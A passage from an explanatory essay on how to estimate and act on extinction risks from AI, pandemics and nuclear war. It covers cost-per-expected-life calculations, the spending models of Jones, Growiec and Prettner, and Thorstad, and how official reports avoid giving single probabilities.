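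One reader, dan.pandori, replied that titotal's choice of numbers fully explained the result, because the errors ranged much more widely than the true risks. titotal reran the simulation with smaller errors and a wider range of true risks, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model assumes large dangers hardly exist. The original settings support this objection, because they give only one danger in 100,000 a true risk above 1%, so a list of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one. If large dangers are that rare, a researcher should distrust any estimate of 6%, but we don't know that they are.

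Jack_S also argued that many people had identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone ranked it against other dangers. titotal suspects that these people influenced one another. The general point about ranking is sound and gives a reason to lower the highest and least certain estimates. How far to lower them depends on how common large dangers are, which the estimates were meant to establish.

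A ranking of dangers can be useful even if the estimates behind it are much too high. A reader, MaxReith, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the danger with the highest one is still the best choice for someone deciding which to prioritize. This doesn't hold when some estimates are much less certain than others. titotal thinks such figures "are more likely to confuse than to elucidate", but still wants people to guard against nuclear war and bioterrorism, which could do terrible harm without killing everyone.

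### What a programme would achieve

Someone deciding whether to pay for a preventive programme needs to know how much it would lower the risk. If it lowers the risk of extinction from *r* to *s*, the expected number of lives saved is (*r* − *s*) times the number of people alive. With 8 billion people alive, a cut of 0.01 percentage points saves an expected 800,000 lives, whether the risk falls from 17% to 16.99% or from 0.4% to 0.39%.

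The level of risk matters when people know only what proportion of it an action would remove. For example, a hypothetical programme costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. The risks in the table are close to Ord's total, the median AI estimates from specialists and superforecasters in the tournament, and the public's answer when asked for odds. These estimates cover different outcomes, so they are used here only as examples of how high the risk might be.

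| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 133 million | $75 |
| 3% | 24 million | $420 |
| 0.4% | 3.2 million | $3,100 |
| 1 in 15 million | 53 | $190 million |

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million or more when they assess safety rules, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* By that standard, the programme is excellent value at any of the first three risks and very poor value at the last. A charity might use a stricter standard, such as charity evaluator GiveWell's 2021 estimate that malaria nets could save a life for about $5,000. The programme still meets that standard at the first three risks, so people who disagree about whether the risk is 0.4% or 17% can agree to fund the programme.

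They can agree only because the programme is so effective. If it removed a millionth of the risk instead of a tenth, the cost per expected life would be $7.5 million at a risk of one in six, $42 million at 3% and $310 million at 0.4%. Only the first would meet the American standard. Nobody has measured how much a given sum spent on AI safety or pandemic prevention changes the chance of extinction, so the share of the risk that a programme removes may be as uncertain as the risk itself.

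Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that, for AI, it is hard even to say what would happen without a prevention programme. AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what would count as "no prevention".

### When the level of risk decides the matter

The case for very large spending depends more on the level of risk. Jones starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. This calculation counts only people alive now. Spread over 20 years, that value could justify spending about 5% of output a year, if the spending removed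 the whole risk.

Jones then allows for less effective spending. His main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction about ten years from now, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade.

That result looks far too high on Jones's own figures. He values the removable half of the risk at about 60% of one year's output, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's output. The model in the March 2025 draft seems to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one in the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the same assumptions would justify spending only if the risk were above about 2.4%. A disagreement over whether the risk is 1% or 3% could therefore change the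 decision about spending on this scale, although it makes no difference to the $10 billion programme.

The level of risk also matters when deciding whether to create a danger at all. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build AI that outperforms people at all economic work. Building it carries a probability *p* that everyone dies at once. If everyone survives, the economy grows by 30% a year. Let *W*₀ be total human welfare without the AI and *W*₁ total welfare with it if everyone survives. Building is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W*₁ is greater than *W*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

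The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a number called the coefficient of risk aversion. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, a coefficient of 1 makes a 45% risk of extinction acceptable. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the 0.0028 in their table.)

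Both of the tournament's medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% and 3%, are above the limit at 1.5 and far below the limit at 1. The comparison is rough, since those forecasts include the chance that nobody builds such a system. Still, two people who agreed about the danger could reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about the value of becoming much richer.

People who also count future generations might expect a high risk to strengthen the case for prevention. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a paper by Thorstad, challenges this with a simple model. Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so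 its value is:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future, however high the risk is. At 20% a century there is twenty times as much risk to remove as at 1%, but the future it would protect is, on average, only a twentieth as long.

The result changes if this century is unusually dangerous and the risk will later fall to almost nothing. The expected future is then very long, and a high risk now makes prevention more valuable. The later risk would have to be extremely small, because, as one reader of the paper noted, even a steady risk of one in 10,000 per century would leave humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years.

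### Ranges, thresholds and policies that don't need a figure

A third group of writers would start with the decision. A risk researcher quoted in Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change what people do, because the number matters only for specific decisions. For the $10 billion programme, the threshold is one in 800,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, and 0.25% if the programme has to compete with malaria nets. An official using the first threshold would only have to judge whether the risk was above one in 800,000, which is much easier than choosing between 0.4% and 17%.

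A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* argues that a measure that halves a risk is worth taking however small the risk was. This is true only if the measure costs very little. Halving a risk of one in 15 million would save an expected 267 lives, which would not justify spending $10 billion even at the American valuation of a life.

Baum takes a more careful view, accepting that numbers matter when they would affect a decision. But, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarises his argument, people often make important decisions about these risks without them. They may learn more from the analysis behind a number, such as how a nuclear war might start or which supplies would run out first. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The reader who told them that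 uncertainty could mean a higher risk as well as a lower one wanted the policies to do more good than harm if the risk is high, too. Better hospital ventilation, for example, might do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible, but fall far short of what an engineered pandemic would require.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, would keep the numbers but show the whole range. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1.1%, which is not the risk in either case. For a programme that has to start now, the average is still the right figure for calculating expected lives saved. But the range shows that it might be worth first funding research that could distinguish the two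 cases.

Official assessments have tended to avoid a single figure. A chart in the 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment by RAND, an American research organisation, uses ovals to compare threats qualitatively (reproduced in Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The first International AI Safety Report, which the British government published in January 2025 with the support of 30 countries, gave no probability that people would lose control of AI. According to the report, some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because the harm would be so great. The Lancet Commission, which is not a government body, printed forecasters' probabilities in 2026.

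Describing the disagreement avoids giving a guess official authority, but it leaves ministers to decide what "modest" means. They could read it as anything from one in a thousand to one in ten. That difference wouldn't matter for the $10 billion programme, but it could matter for a decision about whether to allow a technology at all.
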